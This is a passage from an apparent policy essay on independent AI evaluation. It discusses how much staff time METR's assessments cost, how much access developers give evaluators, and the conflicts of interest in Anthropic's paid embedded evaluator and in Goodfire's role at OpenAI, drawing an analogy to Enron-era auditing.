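METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its acceleration assessment for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. If each interview took an Anthropic employee two hours, including preparation, the interviews would have taken 30 hours of staff time, less than one working week. Collecting data, answering follow-up questions and deciding what to redact presumably took Anthropic's staff much longer.

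METR thanked employees at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for their "substantial effort" on its *Frontier Risk Report*, whose process had no established template. The process should take less effort as companies reuse their access systems and contracts. Embedded evaluators may also save some time because they can look up facts that an outside evaluator would have to request.

Still, the work falls on a small number of people. The engineers who best understand a monitoring system also have to repair it after an incident. A developer could reasonably postpone an interview with them for a week during an emergency. It has less excuse for refusing access to existing records, since granting it takes little of the engineers' time.

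More access doesn't help much if the evaluators can't get through the material. METR and Redwood had so much to read for the Hugging Face investigation that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, is quoted in Mother Jones saying the agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An engineer who spends an hour showing the evaluators which records matter may save them days and prevent mistakes.

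### Evaluators with other business

In September, Anthropic chose Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. That could enlarge the field considerably, since Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months.

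Anthropic will also pay a company to evaluate it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial test, since even the full $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion revenue. But the team at Faculty that does the evaluations might have no other large client. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

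Accenture's other business creates a more serious conflict of interest. It earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A damaging report on Claude could reduce Accenture's own sales. Accenture's experience also gives it useful knowledge of how businesses use the models, but it could share that knowledge as a consultant without judging whether the models are safe.

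Critics of private AI evaluation compare it to accounting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, US law banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. No similar law applies to AI evaluators. Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators separate from its sales staff and make sure their pay doesn't depend on its business with Anthropic, but complete separation would be more convincing.

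Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward, because its main readers are the researchers whose models it helps correct. This makes its work more like consulting than independent assessment. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. Even so, an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines should disclose any acquisition talks in its reports.

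METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it avoids most of these conflicts, but it still relies on the companies for access. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared minimum is most useful to new evaluators, which lack METR's bargaining power and may otherwise accept whatever terms a developer offers. But AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see. A standard for embedded evaluators would also have to cover who chooses the employees they interview, when an observer may be present, and what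 other business the evaluator may have with the developer.
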